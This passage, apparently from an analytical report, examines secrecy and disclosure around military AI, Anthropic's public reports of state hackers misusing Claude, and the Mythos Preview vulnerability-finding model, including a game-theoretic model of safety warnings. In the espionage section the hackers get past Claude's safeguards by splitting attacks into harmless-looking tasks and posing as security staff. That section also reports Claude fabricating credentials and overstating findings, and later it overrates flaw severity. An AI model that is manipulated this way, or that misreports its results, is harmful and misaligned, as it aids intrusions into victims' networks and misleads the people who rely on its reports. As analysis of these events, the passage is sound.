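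Both militaries combine their claims about speed with an assurance that humans make the decisions. The assurance matters legally because an officer who approves a strike has to judge whether the target is lawful and whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive. Confirming that such judgements took 20 seconds would give critics useful evidence. In September 2026 the German site netzpolitik.org reported an analysis that found Lavender in violation of international humanitarian law, in its introduction to an interview with Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, *"Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system"* (2026). The IDF acknowledges the tools, but is most emphatic in denying that they choose targets by themselves or that it uses them unlawfully.

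Silence also protects intelligence methods. If Israel confirmed that it listened through hacked phones, people in Gaza would have more reason to get rid of their phones.

Suppliers have their own reasons to keep quiet. Straight Arrow News' *Pentagon used Anthropic AI in Maduro raid as contract faces review* notes that Anthropic's usage policy bars using its products to facilitate violence, and that a $200 million contract was at risk. Confirming Claude's role in Venezuela would have forced the company to explain how a raid that killed dozens of people complied with the policy. Denying it would have revealed something about a classified operation and angered a customer. A source told Axios that Anthropic was confident the military had always complied with the policy.

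Anthropic did disclose that a user linked to Iran had tried to use Claude to target American naval forces, according to CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military*. Disclosing use by a customer's enemy earns a company goodwill, but it may lose a contract if it discloses the customer's own use. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (Pozniak and Sania, 2026) finds that governments and AI vendors both have weak incentives to disclose such uses, so that "the most consequential deployments are the least visible".

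### Escalation or scrutiny

The best argument that silence limited escalation concerns the American missile strike on an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on the first day of the war. The strike killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, by O'Connor's count, though other reports give totals as high as 175. If Washington had announced that week that its forces had relied too heavily on AI, Iran's leaders might have faced louder demands for revenge, and allied governments might have found it harder to let American aircraft use their bases. Naming the companies involved could also have made their offices and data centres look like legitimate targets.

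This argument has little evidence behind it. Unlike the Soviet pilots in Korea, the American forces were fighting openly, and Iran was already firing back with missiles and drones. Both governments also discussed military AI in public. The American government had been praising its AI tools since March, and in November Iran's ambassador to the United Nations, Gholamhossein Darzi, went before the Security Council and condemned the use of AI as an instrument of "aggression and conflict escalation". Neither government acted as if the other's restraint depended on silence about AI. There is little evidence for the argument in Venezuela either, where the reports about Claude caused a quarrel between the Pentagon and its supplier but no visible change in relations with Caracas.

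The effect on scrutiny is easier to see. The school had once been part of a neighbouring military base, and Defense One reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed that a fence had separated the two by 2016. In March, officials told the New York Times that the error was unlikely to have resulted from new technology. But in September Bloomberg reported, citing officials involved in a Pentagon review, that investigators had blamed outdated intelligence, staff cuts and an over-reliance on AI (summarised in Erfan, 2026, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*). By late November, almost nine months after the strike, the Pentagon had still not published the review.

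The delay itself can cause harm. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told Newsweek that the biggest risk was "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", rather than whether humans or machines make decisions. American forces kept using AI tools throughout the campaign, and CSIS notes that NATO allies also use Maven. Those allies may be repeating mistakes that the review has already identified. Scrutiny can take far longer than nine months. The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017, but *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis of early military AI in Somalia, was not published until November 2026. It found no evidence that the AI had reduced harm to civilians.

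Secrecy during a war can be justified. A military has good reason to hide which phones it has hacked or which satellites it relies on, and an investigation into a bombing takes time. But neither reason justifies withholding the most useful missing facts, which are average review times, error rates and the share of suggestions that analysts reject. Courts, legislators and allies could learn a great deal from these figures about whether human review is meaningful, and publishing them would do little to help an enemy hide. Israel and the United States have both withheld them while publicising the speed of their systems, which suggests that the secrecy has mainly limited scrutiny.

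## Chinese espionage through Claude in 2025: exposing a rival's covert use

Anthropic would not discuss the American military's use of Claude in Venezuela, but it has repeatedly published accounts of foreign spies using the model. In mid-September 2025 the company detected hackers using its programming tool, Claude Code, to break into other organisations' networks. On November 13 it blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group in a report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Governments that detect a rival's secret sometimes keep it, as Washington did with the Soviet pilots in Korea, but a private company has less reason to do so.

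### The campaign

The hackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. The hackers chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude looked for weaknesses, broke in and sorted the stolen data. They got around Claude's safeguards by splitting the work into tasks that looked harmless and by posing as employees of a cybersecurity firm.

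Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, and wrote in its public summary that people had to step in at perhaps four to six points in each hacking campaign. The percentage depends on what counts as work. In two worked examples, the operators spent minutes reviewing what had taken Claude hours, so Claude's share of the time was about 95%. Neither percentage seems to include building the software that directed Claude. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, called this the hardest part in an interview for CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. Klein thought the campaign would have needed about ten people without Claude. Claude also made up some login details and presented public information as secret discoveries, so people had to check its results.

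A victim might have noticed a break-in without knowing that an AI system had carried it out. Anthropic, by contrast, could see what Claude was doing but had to work out who was giving the instructions.

### The case against China

Anthropic had "high confidence" that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored, but its report did not explain why. *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, noted that the company had neither explained this conclusion nor named the targets. Klein gave CyberScoop some of the reasons. The group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and its targets were ones China's Ministry of State Security would have wanted. The hackers mostly worked from 9 to 6, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was more evidence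 he could not disclose.

The hackers' office hours and holidays suggest where they live, but a private business could keep the same schedule. The overlaps with earlier groups are better evidence, though outsiders cannot check them. The term "state-sponsored" is also vague. *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* (Egloff and Smeets, 2021) reproduces researcher Jason Healey's scale of ten degrees of state responsibility, which runs from a government helping to stop the attack to a government using its own cyber forces. In between, it may order an attack, suggest details or merely encourage the attackers.

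A Bloomberg reporter asked China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs about the accusation the next day. According to the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on November 14, 2025* (2025), Lin said he was "not familiar with the specifics", called the accusation groundless and said that China opposes hacking. It was the last question at a press conference that dealt mostly with other matters, above all a dispute with Japan over Taiwan.

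### What Anthropic could have done

Anthropic had four main options once it had found the hackers.

| Response | Defenders | Attacker | US–China relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close the accounts silently | Learn nothing | Loses the accounts but keeps its access to victims' networks | No public effect |
| Tell victims and governments | Victims can remove the intruders | May lose that access too | Governments can protest privately or do nothing |
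| Publish without naming a state | Other organisations learn the method | Learns some of what Anthropic saw | Little pressure on either government |
| Publish and name a state | Likely targets also learn who may be after them | Loses its public anonymity | Beijing has to answer, and Washington may face demands to respond |

Over ten days, Anthropic closed the attackers' accounts as it found them, told affected organisations "as appropriate" and worked with the authorities. About seven weeks later, it published a report that attributed the espionage to China.

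Companies often close accounts without publicity. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026, far more than the company has described individually. If Anthropic had only closed the hackers' Claude accounts in September 2025, it would have alerted the hackers while leaving the victims unaware. The hackers had created a hidden account for getting back into a victim's system and had apparently passed their access on to other teams, so the most urgent step was to tell the victims confidentially.

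Publication helps organisations that the hackers have not yet reached, but it may not hurt the hackers much. Egloff and Smeets argue that exposure does the most damage when it reveals tools nobody knew about, and little when the tools are already public. This group relied overwhelmingly on standard open-source software. It built the system that connected that software to Claude, and could presumably adapt it to another model.

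Naming a state is harder to justify on defensive grounds, since an organisation can repair its network without knowing which government wants to get in. Egloff and Smeets quote Anne Neuberger, then head of cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency, as saying that overworked administrators fix a flaw faster if they know a state intelligence service is exploiting it. But administrators can be told that a government is involved without being told which one. When social media companies announce that they have removed an influence campaign, they mostly name proxies rather than governments, according to NATO StratCom COE's *Attributing Information Influence Operations*.

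Exposure also doesn't seem to deter attackers. Egloff and Smeets cite a Columbia University study of nine hacking groups, which concluded that disclosures had "unequivocally failed" if their purpose was deterrence. The groups did pause their operations, so exposure at least delayed them.

Levite, Lu and colleagues (2022) found in *Managing U.S.-China Tensions Over Public Cyber Attribution* that disagreements about public accusations were increasingly harming relations between the two countries. Lin's brief answer suggests that this accusation did little immediate damage. Beijing was used to such accusations because Washington makes many of them. The United States made 109 of the 164 official attributions by four governments that interface compares in *Official public political attribution of cyber operations*. An accusation from a company also doesn't commit the US government to a response.

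People may not believe a published accusation. *Can you have it both ways?*, an experimental study of unclaimed attacks, argues that targets and third parties tend to reach different conclusions about who was responsible, whatever information they have, because they react with different emotions. A report that persuades Americans may therefore not persuade people in other countries.

### Why Beijing claimed no credit

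Poznansky and Perkoski (2016), in *Attribution and Secrecy in Cyberspace*, apply the distinction between clandestine and covert action to hacking. Attackers almost always have to keep an operation clandestine until it is over, because a warned victim could fix the weakness, but whether to claim it afterwards is a political choice. Attackers who want to coerce the target have reason to claim past successes, because doing so makes their threats more believable. Spies want only information from the target, and could lose their access by claiming credit. States are also less likely to claim attacks than activist groups are, since they are easier to retaliate against and have less need to prove what they can do.

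Both arguments correctly predict that China would not claim the campaign, but this was an easy test because almost any theory of espionage would predict the same.

Poznansky and Perkoski also describe a middle course, in which the attacker privately tells the victim who was responsible, so that the victim can give way without facing public demands for revenge. In April 2025 American media reported that Chinese officials had done something like this at a meeting the previous December, indicating that China was behind attacks on American infrastructure in response to US military support for Taiwan. In the Chinese foreign ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on U.S. Media’s Distorted and False Report* (2025), Lin called the story "complete disinformation". Outsiders can't tell whether the story was true, but if it was, Beijing was acknowledging the attacks in private while denying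 them in public.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, suggested to CyberScoop that the hackers using Claude wanted Anthropic to catch them so that Washington would see what they could do. She reasoned that Chinese state hackers could have used a private model, and must have known that a big American company would be watching for misuse. Egloff and Smeets accept that some attackers want their victims to name them. But a simpler explanation is that the hackers chose Claude because it was better at the job than the alternatives, and accepted the risk of detection.

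### Thin evidence and good publicity

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that Anthropic's report contained no indicators of compromise, traces such as server addresses that other organisations can search for on their own networks. He also said existing security products could already detect the techniques in the report. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but said defenders still did not know which tasks AI had really sped up or how often people had intervened.

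Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately with technology firms, research laboratories and others that have information-sharing agreements with it. This is a good answer for those organisations, but it does not help a small company outside the group, or anyone who wants to check the accusation against China. Independent auditors could do the checking. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, describes how an auditor can examine a laboratory's sensitive information under a non-disclosure agreement. Toner was discussing how laboratories develop AI, but the same arrangement could work for evidence about hackers.

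Other critics thought the report was good advertising. Jones (2025), in *Spotting cybercrime is working for Anthropic's marketing*, argued that the hackers' choice of Claude over a Chinese model such as DeepSeek drew attention to Anthropic's lead, and that Anthropic's disclosures had strengthened its reputation for openness. Anthropic said it published the report to help others defend themselves. It also argued that the abilities the hackers had misused make Claude crucial for cyber defence, which is a reason to buy Claude as well as to keep developing it.

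Anthropic's commercial motive gives it a reason to make the findings sound dramatic, though it doesn't make them false. The company first wrote in its public summary that Claude had made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this a day later to thousands of requests in all, often several per second. But it also volunteered the unflattering detail that Claude had made things up. Jones also cites research suggesting that repeated or vague disclosures can make customers sceptical, so the publicity carries some risk.

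### How a private detector changes the theory

In the model of the Korean case, the detector's choice depended on the gain from publishing (G), the damage from escalation (D) and the chance that somebody else would publish anyway (q). A company would bear only part of the damage if publicity worsened a conflict between two states. If k is its share, it should keep quiet only when

(1 − q)kD > G.

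Suppose D is five times G and nobody else is likely to publish. A government that bears all the damage should stay silent, but a company that bears less than a fifth of it should publish. The company's G may be larger too, since publicity can bring in customers.

Publishing still has drawbacks for a company. Hackers might retaliate against it, and it might lose sales in the country it accuses. Anthropic risked few sales because it did not sell Claude in China, but it had to admit that its safeguards had failed for long enough to let the hackers into several networks.

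Governments also gain less from silence when private groups can detect an operation. Egloff and Smeets point out that companies and academic groups may expose an operation before a government wants them to, and they advise governments that cannot control the information to release it more actively. Anthropic worked with the authorities before publishing, but its report does not mention whether they had any say in the timing.

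Companies have more reason to expose their customers' enemies than to expose their customers, so company reports alone would give a misleading picture of which governments use AI for secret operations.

### Exposures in 2026

Toner reported that by April 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all accused Chinese AI companies of "distillation", meaning training their own models on the outputs of American ones. Anthropic named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, and counted more than 24,000 accounts and 16 million interactions. The American companies had detected the distillation and were also its victims. They had an obvious interest in persuading Congress to protect them, and they were not bound by any government's decision to stay silent.

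In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described operations the company had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One targeted more than 20 government, intelligence, diplomatic and defence organisations. *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026) explains that the activity matched that of Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western agencies consider part of Russia's foreign intelligence service. This time Anthropic published indicators of compromise and could cite a separate Microsoft investigation, which partly answers the critics of 2025. It still gave no overall figures for how much misuse it detects.

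State-linked hackers kept using Claude after the November report showed that Anthropic would expose them, which fits the Columbia finding that exposure does not deter. The Russian case also suggests that attackers may soon lose less time when they are exposed. When security products flagged the group's tools, it used Claude to find the detected parts, change them and put the tools back into use.

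Another case makes attribution look harder. A Chinese-speaking group used Claude to search for software flaws and found several previously unknown ones in a major security product. Anthropic identified two of the group's members as undergraduates at a university in Hunan. CyberScoop summed up the whole report as evidence that AI has removed the skill advantage state hackers once had over lone criminals. If so, an attack's sophistication is no longer much reason to blame a government. Anthropic's wording about attribution was sometimes cautious. AsiaOne's *How Anthropic says Claude was used for weapons, spying and cyber operations* (2026) lists a case concerning Taiwan's air defences in which the company referred only to a "China-based actor".

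The report also covers state-sponsored surveillance from China, Iran and west Africa. Al-Monitor's *China, Iran among countries that have used AI to aid spying* (2026) reports that Anthropic stopped these operations between January and July and warned that governments increasingly use AI to spy on dissidents and ethnic minorities. Some cases were therefore about eight months old when the public heard of them, compared with two months for the 2025 campaign. Anthropic had shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate", but dissidents cannot count on the authorities to pass on a warning when their own government is spying on them.

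David Agranovich, who works on security at Google and founded the team at Meta that disrupts such threats, worried that press coverage would blame Anthropic for the misuse it had uncovered. He warned that companies will stop sharing such findings unless somebody rewards or requires disclosure.

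## Claude Mythos Preview: early warning and the reaction of rivals

In April 2026 Anthropic publicly disclosed that it had an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans. It let only selected organisations use the model and withheld the details of most flaws so that developers could fix them first. The announcement warned defenders, but it also showed competitors how far Anthropic had got. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) starts from this episode and models mathematically how a safety warning can speed up a competitor's research.

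### The leak and the launch

Anthropic had already advertised Claude's skill at finding flaws. On March 6, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found 22 flaws in the Firefox web browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which develops Firefox, rated 14 of them high-severity.

Outsiders learned about Mythos by accident on March 26, when two security researchers found a draft announcement among nearly 3,000 unpublished files that Anthropic had left open on the web (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*). The draft described the model as "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" and set out a plan to give defenders early access. Anthropic blamed human error, closed the files and confirmed the same day that it was testing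 such a model. The plan to warn defenders therefore predated the leak, although the leak may have affected its timing.

The official announcement came twelve days later, on April 7. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, which would use Mythos Preview to search their software for flaws. More than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and said it did not plan to release the model generally. By then Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tools had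 tested five million times.

For many of the flaws that nobody had fixed yet, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from a description of the flaw. Nobody can work out the description from the string, but anyone who later sees the description can recompute the string and check that it matches. Anthropic could later prove that it had known about a flaw by a certain date, without helping attackers in the meantime. The Cold War officials Green and Long describe had no such tool, and usually had to choose between hiding a capability and giving away how it worked. But a hash proves nothing until its owner publishes the description, so in April readers still had to take most of Anthropic's claims on trust.

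### Why patches would have exposed the model

If Anthropic had reported the flaws without mentioning the model that found them, the sudden increase in patches would still have been easy to notice, because software companies publish them. In a May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that Mozilla had fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. A release from the security company Palo Alto Networks included over five times as many patches as usual. Several competing companies would be very unlikely to become so much better at finding flaws in the same few weeks without a common cause.

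Patches and public disclosures would later have revealed the details of the flaws. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* that a patch gives attackers "a roadmap to the bug", because it shows which code the developer changed. By convention, people who find a flaw also publish it 90 days after discovery, or around 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. A flaw found on the day of the announcement would normally have become public by July 6.

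Public records alone might not have shown how strong the model was. In April the security company VulnCheck searched the standard catalogue of software flaws and found 75 entries that mentioned Anthropic. Of these, 40 credited Anthropic's researchers and only one explicitly credited Glasswing. An outsider who saw only these entries would have known that Anthropic was looking for flaws, but could have attributed most of the results to hard work or to Opus 4.6.

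The people involved were a bigger threat to secrecy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of 50 organisations has a 1% chance per month of leaking the secret, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is then about 39% (1 − 0.99^50) in the first month and 78% within three months. Anthropic could have lowered the risk by telling fewer organisations, but then fewer would have been able to repair their software. A laboratory that used such a model only for its own attacks would not face this trade-off, and could probably hide the model for longer.

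### What defenders fixed

By May 22, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they considered serious. Repairs were much slower, especially in open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down because they could not keep up. In early June, Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

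Fixes still lagged far behind discoveries. According to a public dashboard that Anthropic (2026) last updated on November 2, the company had reported 5,087 flaws of all severities in 680 open-source projects, and maintainers had patched 629, or about 12%. The dashboard includes flaws found by other Claude models but leaves out those that Glasswing's partners found in their own products. It also misses some repairs because maintainers do not always announce them.

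Outside experts were unimpressed by the record-keeping. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called the project "a fantastic PR move" and complained that almost nobody had patched the flaws and that Anthropic was withholding the details. Garrity (2026), a VulnCheck researcher, checked the figures in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* and found that Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 repairs while its detailed list contained only 202. Claude also exaggerated the flaws' severity. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude considered 91.5% critical or high-severity, and the maintainers only 51.3%.

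These criticisms are good reasons to distrust the largest totals, but the model clearly found real flaws. Reviewers, nearly all from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of the flaws that Mythos Preview rated as serious in the open-source scans and confirmed that 90.6% were real. Mozilla's 271 repairs are stronger evidence, because its engineers had no reason to fix flaws that didn't exist.

Garrity also found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Somebody else had probably found some of these, and an attacker could have done the same. Anthropic had a large backlog of unreported flaws because people had to check them first. An earlier announcement would have shortened that backlog only if it had also brought in more reviewers and maintainers.

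### How soon rivals caught up

Defenders had less time than Anthropic expected. In April the company estimated that other developers would need six to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking skills, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). On April 30, just over three weeks after the announcement, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in two of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for Mythos Preview. No earlier model had completed it.

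Anthropic kept some of its lead. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the same attack in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 completed it in three. The newer version also completed a second simulation that no previous model had completed. But both companies' models clearly exceeded AISI's earlier trend, in which the length of hacking tasks that AI could complete doubled every 4.7 months.

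By July, anyone could download a model with a weaker version of the capability. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 with open weights, so users can run and modify it on their own computers. Woodward and Rogoyski report in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) that the model completed the 32-step attack once in ten attempts. In another test, which involved exploiting 41 known flaws in a browser component, Kimi K3 never gained full control, while the best closed models did so in about 20 cases.

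GPT-5.5 is poor evidence that Anthropic's warning made its rivals hurry, because a company could hardly develop, test and release a new leading model in response to an announcement three weeks earlier. On April 14, OpenAI expanded a programme for security professionals and introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of an existing model with fewer restrictions on security work (*Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, 2026). The timing suggests a competitive response, but the programme had existed since February, and giving defenders more access is different from speeding up research. Ding accepts that public records cannot show whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule.

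In a podcast interview on April 21, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described Anthropic's presentation of Mythos as "fear-based marketing". Altman had an obvious interest in saying so, but independent critics made similar complaints. Woodward and Rogoyski note that AI companies need enormous investment and have mixed product announcements with alarming statements about what their models might do. Anthropic's warning could be good advertising and still be accurate. Schneier denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. AISI's tests contradict him on closely related skills, though they also suggest that Anthropic overestimated its lead.

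Acknowledging the model also attracted the government's attention. In late April the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House had urged Anthropic not to give more organisations access. In June, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, the US Department of Commerce required Anthropic to get licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, reportedly because of hacking abilities like those of Mythos Preview. The company could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Other laboratories may have noticed that disclosing a dangerous capability can lead to restrictions on selling it.

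### Who knows what in Ding's model

Ding imagines a laboratory that has just run a safety test. The laboratory knows whether the test produced verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability, whether its research has reached an advanced milestone, and how much it would cost to prepare a warning. Its rival sees only whether the laboratory issues a warning. A warning proves that the danger is real, so defenders can act on it, but it contains no direct information about the laboratory's progress. The rival then either keeps to its planned schedule or accelerates.

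The rival has more to gain from accelerating if the laboratory is advanced, because it has a valuable lead to catch up with. It also has a reason to be careful, since rushing a dangerous technology could cause an accident that hurts both companies. Dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, so a warning is evidence of progress even though it does not mention any.

Let b be the laboratory's return from warning, which includes the value of better defences and any outside reward. Let k be the cost of preparing the warning, x the chance that the rival accelerates in response, and K the loss this would cause the laboratory. The laboratory issues a warning when

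k ≤ b − Kx.

K is larger for an advanced laboratory because it has a lead to lose. An advanced laboratory may therefore stay silent when a less advanced one with the same evidence and costs would warn.

The rival understands this and discounts the warning. In Ding's numerical example, a laboratory with a dangerous finding has a 70% chance of being advanced. Because advanced laboratories are more likely to stay silent, the rival puts the chance at only 60% after a voluntary warning. The rival does not doubt the danger, whereas Altman questioned how serious it was when he spoke of "fear-based marketing".

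The example also shows why the rival accelerates after some warnings and not others. It sets b at 4 and K at 3 for an advanced laboratory and 1 for any other, and spreads the cost of warning evenly between 0 and 12. Accelerating pays only if the chance that the laboratory is advanced is at least 60%. Suppose the rival never accelerated. Both kinds of laboratory would then warn equally often, the chance would stay at 70%, and the rival would be missing an opportunity. Now suppose it always accelerated. An advanced laboratory would warn only if the cost was below 1, which happens 8.3% of the time, and any other laboratory if it was below 3, which happens 25% of the time. The chance that a warning came from an advanced laboratory would be

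(0.7 × 0.083) / (0.7 × 0.083 + 0.3 × 0.25) ≈ 44%,

and accelerating would be a mistake. The two sides' choices are consistent only when the rival accelerates after 60.6% of warnings, which brings the chance to exactly 60%.

### When rewards and private channels change the result

Ding compares two levels of return, then adds a confidential channel through which a laboratory can tell some defenders without the rival noticing. All the parameters are invented, so only the direction of the changes is meaningful.

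| | Return of 4 | Return of 7 | Return of 4 with a confidential channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced laboratories that report a danger they have found | 18.2% | 33.3% | 31.3%, about a third of them confidentially |
| Other laboratories that report one | 28.3% | 50.0% | 32.6% |
| Chance that a public warning came from an advanced laboratory | 60.0% | 60.9% | 60.0% |
| Public warnings after which the rival accelerates | 60.6% | 100% | 8.3% |
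| Change in accident risk, in percentage points | −0.024 | +0.077 | −0.159 |

Without any warnings, the accident risk in the example is 3.6%, so all the changes are small. When a danger exists, a public warning lowers the risk by 3 percentage points and acceleration raises it by 4. At a return of 4, the rival accelerates often enough to add about 2.4 points per warning on average, so warnings still reduce the risk slightly. At a return of 7, more laboratories warn, but the rival accelerates every time and the warnings increase the risk overall. Warnings begin to do more harm than good at a return of 4.95, and the risk is lowest at about half that return.

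As the return rises from 4 to 7, the rival's behaviour gets worse, but an official who judged a reward scheme by its published warnings could easily miss this. The number of warnings rises, their accuracy stays perfect, and the share that come from advanced laboratories hardly changes.

But Ding also proves that voluntary warnings always reduce the risk if a laboratory's only reason to warn is to prevent an accident that would hurt it too. The laboratory uses its own resources to warn and suffers from the rival's acceleration, so it would warn only if the protection outweighed the added danger. In the example, the return without any outside reward is 0.75, and warnings lower the risk by 0.020 percentage points.

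Altman's accusation matters because publicity is an outside reward. If Anthropic gained customers or investors by warning about Mythos, its willingness to warn is no longer good evidence that the warning made people safer. The rewards David Agranovich wanted for companies that share findings about misuse could have the same problem if those findings also reveal how advanced the companies' models are.

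The confidential channel lets advanced laboratories warn defenders without the rival finding out. It reaches fewer defenders, so in the example its return is 0.25 lower. An advanced laboratory prefers it when 3x is more than 0.25, which means the rival accelerates after more than 8.3% of public warnings. Above that rate, all advanced laboratories would switch to the confidential channel, public warnings would come only from laboratories with no lead worth chasing, and the rival would have no reason to accelerate. The threat of this switch keeps acceleration down to 8.3%, although most advanced laboratories that report still do so publicly.

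Ding's result depends on the rival not seeing the report. In Project Glasswing, by contrast, Anthropic kept many software flaws secret but announced the model to everybody, and one of its launch partners was Google, which develops competing models. A real laboratory would find it difficult to keep such a report from its rivals, because some of the companies that most need a warning about software flaws also build AI.

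### What the model leaves out

In Ding's model, a rival has to infer progress from a warning about danger, but Anthropic announced its progress directly. On April 7 it published benchmark results comparing Mythos Preview with its next-best model, and *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) described Mythos Preview as "strikingly capable at computer security tasks". A rival that believed these statements had no reason to doubt that the warning reflected progress. Ding deliberately leaves out direct claims of progress to find out whether a warning alone can provoke a rival. Ding's model therefore applies better to a laboratory that reports a danger but does not disclose its test scores.

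The model also assumes that the rival can still catch up. If the laboratory's lead were too large, news of it would discourage the rival from investing, and the advanced laboratory would have more reason to speak than others. Mythos did not have such a lead, given how close GPT-5.5 came. The model also does not cover an accident that mostly hurts outsiders. If a warning protects a laboratory's own customers while the rival's acceleration endangers everyone else, the laboratory may warn even though this makes the world less safe.

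Ding predicts only that advanced laboratories will warn the public less often, so the public warning from Anthropic, an advanced laboratory, does not refute the prediction. Testing it would require counting the dangerous findings that laboratories kept to themselves. Ding suggests requiring laboratories to give an oversight body confidential records of their safety tests, and researchers could then compare those records with the public warnings.

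### Earlier models of AI races

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI, each of which can go faster by taking fewer safety precautions. It finds that the danger increases as the teams learn more about one another's capabilities, and even about their own. A team that knows a competitor is just behind has a reason to cut precautions to stay ahead, and would have less to gain from any particular cut if it knew nothing about its position. This seems to favour secrecy between laboratories.

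Ding's results are more favourable to disclosure because defenders also hear the warning and repair their systems, which can lower the risk even if the rival speeds up. Ding also treats secrecy as a decision, whereas the teams in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model cannot choose what the others know. Ding notes that the same is true of more recent race models, such as that of Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager (2024). When laboratories can choose whether to disclose, a rival also learns something from which ones do.

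### The Navier–Stokes rumour

Ding's best evidence that laboratories react to news of a rival's progress is that a false rumour led OpenAI to start work on the Millennium Prize problems. Ding says this work began a few days after the rumour, although OpenAI says it began the same day. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), Altman later wrote that OpenAI had heard that Anthropic's models had solved a major problem, and "were curious if ours could do it too". OpenAI executives told reporters that the solution had cost "millions of dollars".

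This is close to what Ding means by acceleration, which includes moving computing power to an immediate push for results. But OpenAI had started training the model four days before the rumour, which led the company to spend money on a spectacular test of a system it was already building. It would be a much more serious step for a rival to bring forward the training of a dangerous new model, and this episode does not show that a rumour would be enough to cause that.

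OpenAI also faced no danger that would hold it back. In Ding's example, the rival accelerates after a warning only if it sees at least a 60% chance that the laboratory is advanced. Without the danger, and with the other numbers unchanged, a 30% chance would be enough. A rumour about a proof should therefore provoke a rival more easily than a warning about hacking, and we can infer little from OpenAI's reaction about how it would respond to such a warning.

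The dispute over credit makes OpenAI's motive less clear. Tristan Buckmaster, who worked with Levent Alpöge on the result behind the rumour, alleged that OpenAI had heard about their method as well as their progress, according to Scientific American. If so, OpenAI may have acted because it had a promising approach and not just because it feared falling behind. OpenAI denies having seen their work, although it cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models. It says it first set its agents to work on every open Millennium problem, with separate groups trying to prove and to disprove the Navier–Stokes conjecture. It says it concentrated on Navier–Stokes only after about 100 agents had solved a version of the Euler problem in some 50 hours. A company that already knew the method would have had little reason to search so widely, but the only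 evidence outsiders have for this sequence is OpenAI's own account.

Silence did not protect Alpöge and Buckmaster, because an exaggerated rumour of their result still reached OpenAI. In Ding's model, a silent laboratory never provokes its rival, because nothing leaks. Suppose that a silent laboratory's progress has a 30% chance of leaking, and that the rival always accelerates when it does. At a return of 4, with the rival's response to warnings held at 60.6%, an advanced laboratory would be willing to spend up to 3.1 on preparing a warning, compared with 2.2 if secrets never leaked. Anthropic faced this situation after March 26, when its competitors could already read about Mythos in the press but most of the defenders who needed to prepare did not yet have access to the model.

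## OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face and Medicare: two disclosure delays compared

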